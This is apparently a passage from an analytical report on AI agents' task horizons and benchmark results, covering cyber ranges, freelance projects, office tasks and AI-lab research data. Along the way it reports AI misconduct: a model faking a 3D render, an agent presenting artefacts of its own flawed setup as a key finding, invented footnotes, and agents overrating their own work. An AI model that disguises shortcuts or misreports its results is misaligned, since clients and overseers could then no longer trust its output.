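Another firm, Lyptus Research, measured 50% horizons for offensive cybersecurity using 291 tasks and ten security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached about three hours with two million tokens, and that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That gain equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate, so comparisons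 between tests with different token limits can be badly misleading.

AISI has since moved to a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only an objective, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the research department. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

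GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours of running time. Neither Help Net Security nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives a human time for the attack, so this figure doesn't show that it would take a person a working week. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, but that doesn't show how long an expert would need to break in. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is good evidence that agents can choose their own methods over a long unsupervised run, but the goal was fixed and easy to check, so the result bears on the weak reading.

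The table collects horizons from these sources. Rows with the same letter are at least roughly comparable, and a dash marks a row that is not comparable with any other. The OSWorld 2.0 rows are the rough conversions described above.

| Domain | Model | Date | Horizon in human time | Success level | Source | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, science questions | Best models | July 2025 | 50–200 minutes | 50% | METR | A |
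| Computer use | Best models | March 2025 | About 2 minutes | 50% | METR | A |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5–66) | 50% | Lee | B |
| Software | Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 50% | METR | B |
| Software, new suite | GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 40 hours, from press reports | Presumably 50% | Faisal | – |
| Cybersecurity, 2 million tokens | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2026 | 3.1 hours | 50% | The Decoder | C |
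| Cybersecurity, 10 million tokens | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2026 | 10.5 hours | 50% | The Decoder | C |
| Cybersecurity, 2.5 million tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | 16 minutes | 80% | AISI | – |
| Computer use, OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Roughly 20 minutes | 50% | Converted from *OSWORLD 2.0* | D |
| Computer use, OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | Later in 2026 | Roughly 75 minutes | 50% | Converted from Snorkel AI | D |
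| Making coffee | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2026 | About 2 minutes | Not stated | METR | – |

### Feedback or eyesight?

One possible reason for the spread in time horizons is that some kinds of work are easier to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each attempt has to be scored, which a program can do for code and mathematics but not for the choice of a new research direction. Newsroom America gives that choice as an example of work whose success is slow to confirm. Another possible reason is that agents do worse when they have to see, click or move.

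Results from software, mathematics and cybersecurity can't show which of these explanations is right, because in all three an agent works mainly with text and a program can check the answer. Computer use is more informative, since it involves screens but often has checkable results. In OSWorld 2.0, programs that inspect the final files and accounts supply over 88% of the score, and language models judge the rest. Time horizons for computer use are still short, so checkable answers alone aren't enough to produce long horizons. METR's November 2026 update included the opposite case, a task done in text with no answer to check. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, a failure that trouble reading screens can't explain.

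However, companies haven't necessarily trained their models on a task just because it can be checked. Each OSWorld 2.0 task needs a consistent set of records, two people to test it, and often working copies of several websites, while a programming exercise may need only a file of tests. Without figures from the companies on how much their models train in each domain, we can't rule out that a lack of training explains part of the computer-use gap.

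Perception seems to matter less than it did in 2025. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 avoided much of the clicking by devoting 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to programs, yet it completed only 13% of the tasks. Its partial score on tasks that require visual precision was 51.2%, slightly above its overall score. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower on those tasks than overall, 43.9% against 48.9%, so perception still limits some models. But XLANG Lab found that agents scored lowest when they had to recover unstated facts, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or notice a change partway through. These difficulties can also arise in projects done entirely in text.

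The two explanations may also apply to different parts of the trend. The need for perception could explain why computer use started so far behind software, and automatic feedback could explain why its time horizon has grown about as fast. Driving also needs perception, and failed attempts on a public road can cause serious damage, which would fit its slower progress. This is only a guess, because there are so few domains to compare.

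### From one domain to another

If METR's old ratio still held, a forty-hour software horizon would imply a computer-use horizon of 24 to 60 minutes, which is not far from the roughly 75 minutes for Opus 5. If both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would reach forty hours about two years after software did.

The ratio is an unreliable basis for forecasts, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that even within METR's own suite, equal multiples of human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty, so a fiftyfold gap may be easy to close at one point on the scale and hard at another. Success in a harder domain also doesn't guarantee success in an easier one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that domains differ in their inputs, outputs and demands for checking. Some domains may not have a meaningful time horizon at all, since METR found that neither the length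 of a video nor the price of a freelance programming job predicts failure well.

Success rates can also vary widely within a field. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Most projects also combine several kinds of work, and failure in a small part can make the whole project fail. Suppose a 40-hour project has 38 hours of programming and two hours of work in office software, and an agent has a 40-hour software horizon and a 75-minute computer-use horizon. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Mythos Preview's in both kinds of work, it would have about a 51% chance of completing the programming and a 40% chance of completing the office work. If the two parts succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the project is about 21%. An agent that can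 do the office work through code may have a better chance, but only if the office programs allow it.

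## What share of real freelance projects can agents complete?

The most direct way to learn how often agents can complete whole projects is to test them on real ones. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) does this with jobs that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Scale AI chose freelance work because each job is self-contained and comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable.

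### Old jobs as new tests

To build the set, Mazeika and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. They report that 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects. After they discarded many of these and added a few dozen from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 fields. Each consists of a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work. One client supplies pictures of earbuds and wants a 3D model and five short product animations. Another wants a browser game in which players merge falling objects into bigger ones.

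The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, but the median was only 11.5 hours, because a few very long jobs (up to 450 hours) pull the average up. Most projects therefore took well under a working week. The times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, and one with this mean and median puts about 18% of projects, or roughly 40 of the 240, above forty hours. The projects' total value was about $144,000, and the median price was $200. The freelancers reported the hours themselves, and 16% of projects have no reported time. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the times somewhat realistic because they rise with the freelancers' pay.

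The researchers excluded physical work, work that requires a team, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded jobs that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and made sure that every brief and its files contained all the necessary information. Unlike a real freelancer, who can ask what the client meant, the agents were told not to ask questions.

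The runs are therefore strictly unsupervised, but the projects are less open-ended than much paid work. The client has usually fixed the goal, often in great detail, but not the method or how good the result has to look. The customer study would probably not have qualified, because the worker would have to agree with the client on which customers count as lost.

### The reasonable client

Three trained evaluators, rather than clients, score each project. They read the brief, compare the agent's work with the professional's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They give it a 1 if it falls short, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's work, and a 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or 3 from a majority of the evaluators.

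The researchers first tried a checklist for each project, but an agent's design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators now judge the work as a whole. They make the same allowances for the agent as for the professional, so if the professional left out something minor, the agent may too. An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, and evaluators can stop early when they find a flaw that makes the work unusable.

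Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because evaluators who reject nearly every project will mostly agree by chance. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined all the work that evaluators had passed. Two of them also checked agents' work on 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. A sample of 50 is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best score at the time. So the 2025 scores were certainly low, but the true rates could have been a few points higher.

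### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were cheaper than average, so they accounted for only 1.2% of the total value.

Agents succeeded so rarely that the automation rate could barely show progress, so the researchers also had evaluators compare pairs of agents and say whose work was closer to acceptable. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The professionals' work has a fixed score of 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Manus scored 509, which means the odds were about 17 to 1 that evaluators would favor a professional's work over its work. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, though nearly all their work was still unacceptable.

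The table gives selected scores from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, and the number of projects that each percentage implies.

| Agent | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Cowork scaffold | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
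| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by a single project, so small differences mean little. Scale Labs gives no margin of error, but an ordinary sampling calculation puts Fable 5's rate on projects like these between about 12% and 21%. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck. Newer models don't always do better, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects, half as many as Manus had.

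Early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score, which Clark (2026) put at 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. Fable 5 completed 35 of them. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) adds that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, so leaving them out shouldn't have biased the score much. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes in the full set, which would mean that Fable 5 completed three of the 22.

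The July leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, all of which came out later. The best current agents may therefore do better than 15.8%.

### Eight seconds instead of eight minutes

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons that evaluators gave in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Of the agents' work, 45.6% was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. These shares add up to more than 100% because one piece of work could have several faults.

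Some of the work was crude, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes and robotic voice-overs. Other faults would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. Agents succeeded mostly at sound editing, image generation, report writing and collecting data from the web.

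When newer agents fail, their work looks more convincing. One client supplied an old floor plan, photographs and measurements of an apartment and wanted the bathroom redesigned. The brief required three designs, each with at least three realistic pictures, and the 3D models behind them. It also required six furniture layouts and several technical plans. The professional who did the job reported spending 22 hours on it.

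A designer would normally build the bathroom as a 3D model and have a program calculate a picture, called a render, from it. The client can then ask for another angle or different tiles, and the new picture will show the same room. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5 instead built a malformed model with no surface textures and used an image generator to make an attractive picture. The picture looked like a render but did not come from the model, so the model could not have been used to show the client the same room from another angle.

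Fable 5 did better on the same project. For another client, it had to redesign an engagement ring around a differently shaped stone. The ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone had a crude, rounded design that looked unprofessional. CAIS shows three examples of Fable 5's work and says none would pass as finished. Three projects are too few to show how common each fault now is, but these three fail mainly on accuracy and polish, whereas many of the 2025 attempts failed because files were missing or wouldn't open.

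### A day, a desktop and a critic

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from a better set-up. In 2025, sessions in the researchers' own computer-use scaffold ended after an hour by default. Agents could spend up to $30 on a project but spent an average of $2.34.

In 2026, Center for AI Safety staff gave each agent up to 24 hours of running time per project. They ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, and added a tool for clicking and typing on a screen. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

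CAIS also added a critic, a second agent that opens the first agent's files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the critic finds nothing more to correct or the budget runs out. According to CAIS, agents tend to overrate their own work, and the critic improves the results in practice. No human takes part, so the runs remain unsupervised.

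The older scores on the leaderboard come from the older set-ups, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the models. A longer time limit and more software were apparently not enough by themselves. The developers told Brand and Burnham that Opus 4.5 already had both, and it completed only nine projects. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in the same scaffold with a critic, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Fable 5 also had a larger budget, which was meant to offset its higher prices, but CAIS has not yet studied in detail how much scores depend on spending. This near-doubling therefore seems to come mostly from the better model, while the critic may explain a good part of the earlier rise.

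Even the new set-up may understate what the models can do. Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents have to use less capable alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

A success rate of 15.8% is far from useful to a client who just wants the job done. A run at Fable 5's $150 limit costs less than the median project price of $200. But if every run used the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for a professional. Somebody would also have to check all the failed results to find the acceptable one.

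### A judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so CAIS built an AI agent to act as an automated judge. The judge opened both versions of a project in the appropriate programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. CAIS adjusted the judge's acceptance threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the 3.3% found by human evaluators, then applied the same judge to two newer models.

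The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, 2.9 times the 6.25% that people passed. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8%, 2.3 times the 8.33% that people passed. GPT-5.5 did about twice as well as the earlier agents by people's ratings, but more than five times as well by the judge's. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), so its scores could help to compare models, but they were too high to show what share of the work was acceptable.

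CAIS's explanation is that judging a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes inside, and agents are still poor at using 3D software. A threshold that worked for obviously broken files may therefore let through work that only looks finished.

The critic is also an agent, so it presumably misses some of the same errors. The fake render reached the evaluators even though GPT-5.5's set-up included a critic. Either the critic missed it or the budget ran out before the agents fixed it.

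### Is it mostly design?

Brand and Burnham object that the index leaves out much remote work. Evaluators must be able to inspect everything in a web viewer, so the set leans towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design and other work that people can see or hear. It excludes desktop programs and the parts of websites that run on a server. AI models are generally weaker with images and sound than with text, so this mix probably lowers their scores.

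The researchers also left out content writing and related fields because AI systems could already do many of those projects. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, since projects that every agent can do are of little use for measuring it. But it makes the automation rate a poor estimate of the share of all freelance work that agents can complete.

Mazeika and colleagues defend the set's breadth by noting that earlier tests concentrate on software, research and writing, where models already do relatively well. Most of Upwork's categories involve other kinds of work. The projects' average length matches that of 275 completed Upwork jobs from a random sample of freelancers, which suggests that the researchers did not pick unusually long ones.

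Their evidence on the mix of work is weaker. They estimated it by classifying the names of Upwork's categories, so a category with a handful of jobs counted as much as one with thousands. They acknowledge that software makes up a larger share of the jobs than of the categories. The set is therefore broad but not representative of what clients buy.

Including software and writing jobs could raise the completion rate considerably. As a hypothetical example, if they made up half of all freelance jobs, and an agent completed 60% of them and 15.8% of the rest, its overall rate would be about 38%. Including the other excluded jobs would probably lower the rate, because agents may well do worse on jobs that involve a team or a client who keeps changing the request. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people on the kinds of work they left out.

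### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons depend on tasks being harder for agents when they take people longer. To test this on the freelance projects, CAIS grouped them by how long they take people and compared agents' success rates. The rates were flat or rose slightly with project length, so CAIS decided not to calculate time horizons.

A decline like the one in METR's results should have been visible even with only 38 successes. If Fable 5's success rate had fallen as steeply with project length as Claude Mythos Preview's did on METR's tasks, and had been 15.8% at the median length of 11.5 hours, Fable 5 would have completed about 45% of two-hour projects and 6% of forty-hour ones.

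CAIS's explanation is that human time is only one of many things that make a project hard for an agent. A professional can transcribe music or test a fast-moving game quickly, but current agents can't do either. Agents can also finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham, who could examine only the ten public projects, think the long ones take people so much time because they involve a lot of fiddly detail. The earbud animations took a reported 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. People may spend much of that time adjusting things by hand, which need not be difficult for an agent that can make the same adjustments through code.

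Longer projects may still be harder for agents, despite the flat curve. If the long projects more often involve kinds of work that agents are good at, that could hide the effect of length. For example, a ten-minute animation may well be harder for an agent than a one-minute one, even if both are easier than transcribing a song. CAIS would have to compare long and short projects of the same kind to find out, and 38 successes across 23 fields are too few for that. Mistakes in the freelancers' reported hours would also make any real decline look shallower.

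Still, for a client choosing which freelance projects to give to an agent, the kind of work matters more than whether it would take a person a day or a week. If the completion rate doesn't fall as projects get longer, Fable 5 completed six or seven of the roughly 40 projects in the set that take people more than forty hours. That would be enough for a version of the limit that requires only one unsupervised success on a week-long project, as judged by people, but not for one that requires success half the time.

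## How well do agents do the ordinary tasks of an office?

The freelance projects lean towards design, video and other work that people judge by eye. Office workers mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and charts, which suit language models better. Agents score higher on office tasks, and on one well-known test they match or beat professionals most of the time. But when tested by an employer, they fell short of the standard it sets for its own staff.

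### An employer tests its own work

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks benchmarks, gave six models 11 tasks based on Epoch's own work. The tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the same background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

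*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades agents' work on each task against a rubric of requirements that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. The score is the share of requirements met, and at 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for changes.

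An agent that scores 65% may be less than two-thirds of the way to finishing the job. If a chart is graded on 20 requirements, an agent could meet 13 of them by plotting the right numbers, labelling the axes, citing the source and so on, and still produce a chart that no reader could follow. The requirements it misses may also be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. A manager also doesn't know in advance which requirements the agent missed, so somebody has to check everything.

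That checking can take real effort. In one task, Astra had to run a small pilot experiment to test other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have treated the blank answers as a fault in the set-up, raised the limit and run the experiment again. Astra instead presented them as a key finding about what the models could do. Its conclusion would have misled readers unless they looked at how the runs ended.

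Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when making a graphic, but it included so much information that the chart's point was lost. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple version. In general, agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The 65% therefore covers only tasks that agents still fail. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once agents can do them, the average could stay the same for years while agents take over more of the work.

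Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two later models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for employees either.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho tried to automate three of his own tasks. Claude Code rebuilt the website of a complex economic model, a job that Ho guesses would take a person several days. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser agent, copied an article to a publishing platform, part of a job that takes Ho about two hours, but it made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, and Ho gave it around forty comments over two rounds. Its revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather start again.

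Ho adds that he usually gets many comments on his own drafts. An agent barred from getting human help must therefore meet a higher standard than an office employee normally does.

Epoch's tasks are close to what the strong reading of the limit requires, since they come from ordinary work and people set the standard. If Ho's estimates are roughly right, many of the tasks would take a person less than a week, so agents' failures on them are evidence against the claim that agents can reliably do week-long projects. But 11 tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and another employer might have accepted the crowded chart.

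### GDPval and a day's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more jobs, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The paper gives an average human time of seven hours, although its summary table has a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of four. Three-quarters of the tasks take eight hours or less, so few are week-long projects.

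Experts from the same occupation compare unlabeled work by the agent and a professional, then pick the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. This comparison doesn't show how close the newer model is to the level of professionals.

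Work that loses a GDPval comparison may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work. Most often, the experts called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for work that, for example, gives a wrong diagnosis or recommends fraud. Even a small share of such mistakes is a serious problem if nobody reviews the work.

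Reviewing it takes up much of the time the agent saves. On GDPval's public tasks, a professional needs 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 about four and a half, which makes GPT-5 90 times faster. But an expert takes 109 minutes to assess the result and must do the whole task if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues put GPT-5's success rate at 39%, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

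This is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task without AI. With the same times and a 74% success rate, the total falls to about 219 minutes, which is 1.85 times faster. Even an agent that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times faster if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking it.

GDPval's results also give some reason to doubt that near parity extends to a week's work. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks took humans longer. The freelance projects showed no such decline.

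The detailed briefs help too. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data and how to format the result.

### A week's project cut into pieces

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Mercor had teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers act out 33 client projects in full before any agent was involved. Each project lasted five to ten days. One expert played the customer, and the others took roles such as partner or associate. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides.

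Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do with the files from these projects. A project has 166 files on average, and the agent has to find the relevant ones using applications such as mail, chat and spreadsheets. Brand and Burnham note that the files include duplicates and half-finished work on unrelated projects, which makes the setting messier than GDPval's.

People did the week-long projects, and agents were given pieces of them that experts estimated would take an expert just under two hours on average. When other experts did 96 of the tasks, they took an average of 1.37 hours. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, with instructions on which share price and earnings figure to use. About 88% of the tasks require only a written reply, and agents scored lower on the rest, which require creating or editing a file.

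A language model grades the answer against a rubric with about four requirements on average, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. In January 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate, 24.0%, although it met 39.5% of the requirements on an average task. By February Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30% of tasks. These rates may understate how well agents would do on typical office tasks, because the experts tested their tasks on leading models and then made the tasks harder.

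A rubric score can't simply be converted into a pass rate. If every task had four requirements and Gemini 3 Flash had an independent 39.5% chance of meeting each one, it would have passed only 2.4% of the tasks, a tenth of the real figure. But some tasks have just one requirement, and in others a single wrong number can probably spoil several answers. Similarly, an average of 65% on Epoch's rubrics could include several perfect results or none. We know that none of the work was good enough only because Hong and colleagues also judged whether they would accept it.

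Agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the time. Over eight attempts at each task, it passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once and 11.0% every time. A person could pick the right answer from several runs, but that would be human intervention.

### Simulated companies and client matters

Some newer tests have agents act inside a simulated business. *ThinkingBox-Bench*, which *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses, has 516 support tasks at an online bank, a consulting firm, a car insurer, a retailer and a hotel-booking business. The agent handles requests from customers or employees, and a simulated user supplies private information. The agent passes only if the company's records end up exactly as specified. It fails if it makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard form, which may be fair if other software has to read the record.

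*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has longer assignments in banking, law and consulting. In one, the agent acts as outside counsel on four legal matters, working through 70 stages and about 600 documents. This is much closer to a long project than a two-hour question is. But a program grades the answers, so success would support only the weaker interpretations of the limit.

Success rates on other workplace tests are well below what an employer would need. In July 2026 PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that agents could complete about one in four assignments that a group at UC Berkeley collected from working professionals. On AutomationBench, a test of automating business processes, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on AA-Briefcase, another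 workplace test, so the best agent for an office depends on the work.

Newer models can be quite consistent on narrower tasks. In a test of spreadsheet and report analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to an OpenAI claim reported by IBTimes UK. The same report describes a legal test with scoring closer to how a client would judge the work, in which a submission with even one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, however good the rest is.

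### Near parity and mostly failure

In February 2026, the best agent matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval comparisons but on only 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, the agent gets all the information it needs at the start, so missing information can't explain the gap.

The difference probably comes mostly from the kind of work. GDPval is largely research and writing, delivered as text or Microsoft Office files, whereas the freelance set excludes writing and is mostly visual and audio work.

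Brand and Burnham argue that a high score on either test would not mean that agents could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets one fixed prompt, with no discussion of what the client wants and no company policies or strategy to take into account. They expect agents that score highly to change office jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* draws a similar conclusion from the first GDPval results. Models did well when the prompt held everything they needed, and apparently less well in occupations that depend on working out what a client wants.

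Epoch's own test fits this argument, since agents with only the background a new employee would have failed at tasks that mostly involved text, data and code. But some of their failures had other causes. Astra could have recognised its token limit as a mistake without knowing anything about Epoch.

Ho also cites AI's small economic effects as a sign that GDPval overstates what agents can do. This is weaker evidence, because new technology can take a long time to spread even when it works. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to change the whole economy.

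In each test, the agent also starts with part of the job already done, including the decision that the task is worth doing. The table compares what agents are given with what an employee or freelancer might have to do.

| Test | What the agent gets | What a worker might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's tasks | A chosen task and a new employee's background | Notice that the task needs doing |
| GDPval | A precise brief and only the files it needs | Find the files and work out what the client wants |
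| APEX-Agents | The files from a project that people have carried out, and a specific request | Carry out the project and decide which questions matter |
| *ThinkingBox-Bench* | A request, the tools to handle it and a simulated user with the missing details | Deal with people who are vague, mistaken or away |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | A client matter already divided into stages | Divide up the work and decide when each part is good enough |
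| Remote Labor Index | A complete brief and all the input files | Ask what the client meant and handle changes of mind |

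## How long are the tasks agents complete inside AI companies?

Each of these tests uses a set of tasks that someone chose in advance. AI companies can also observe how agents do on the real work their own researchers give them. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents ought to do at least as well at AI companies as in most offices, because the researchers know the tools well and some have models that nobody outside can buy.

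### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI first published data of this kind in September 2026. The data came from its researchers' sessions with coding agents, where "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and it grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. These times are estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

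OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removes many of the most open-ended ones, because a session may not show whether a research plan was any good, whereas it is easy to tell whether a repaired program runs. The success rates therefore overrepresent work that is easy to check, even though the briefs are real.

Researchers also keep much of the open-ended work for themselves. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the findings. Between January and August, agents did more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

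In November OpenAI extended the data to October. Since March, the success rate had risen from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time but built environments for training and testing models successfully 29% of the time, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Their success rate at launching training runs was 35%, less than half their success rate at monitoring such runs.

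With differences this large, the average depends heavily on what researchers ask for. If they gave agents equal numbers of technical questions and environments to build, the average success rate would be about 50%. If questions rose to 70% of the total, it would be 59%, even though the agents had not improved at either. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

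It is also unclear how many of the successes were unsupervised. TechRadar describes the 46% as tasks completed without human intervention. But in the September data, a task could count as a success even if someone had intervened, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If the same was true in October, agents would have completed fewer than 18% of tasks of that length unsupervised.

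### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship model, but the chart covers only one period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares both companies' data with task horizons inferred from benchmarks. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The benchmark horizons are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

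Those multiples imply 80% horizons of about 6 hours for Google's agents and 9 hours for OpenAI's, so Naam is comparing minutes with roughly a working day rather than with the working week reported at 50% success.

OpenAI published success rates for two groups of tasks, which are enough to fit METR's curve as a rough check. The table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

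| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
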